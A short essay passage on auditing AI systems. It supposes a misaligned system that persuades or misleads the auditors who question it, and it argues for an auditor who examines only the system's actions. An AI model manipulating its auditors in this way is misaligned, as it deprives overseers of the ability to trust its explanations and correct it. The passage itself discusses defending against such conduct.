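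If a misaligned system tried to persuade its auditors, they would be in much the same position as the woman with five confidants. Five auditors who all questioned the system and relied on its explanations could fail together. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate, so talking to the system for longer might not help. It would be safer to have at least one auditor who never talks to the system and checks only what it has done, much as Freund examined a slow login without deciding whether he trusted Jia Tan.
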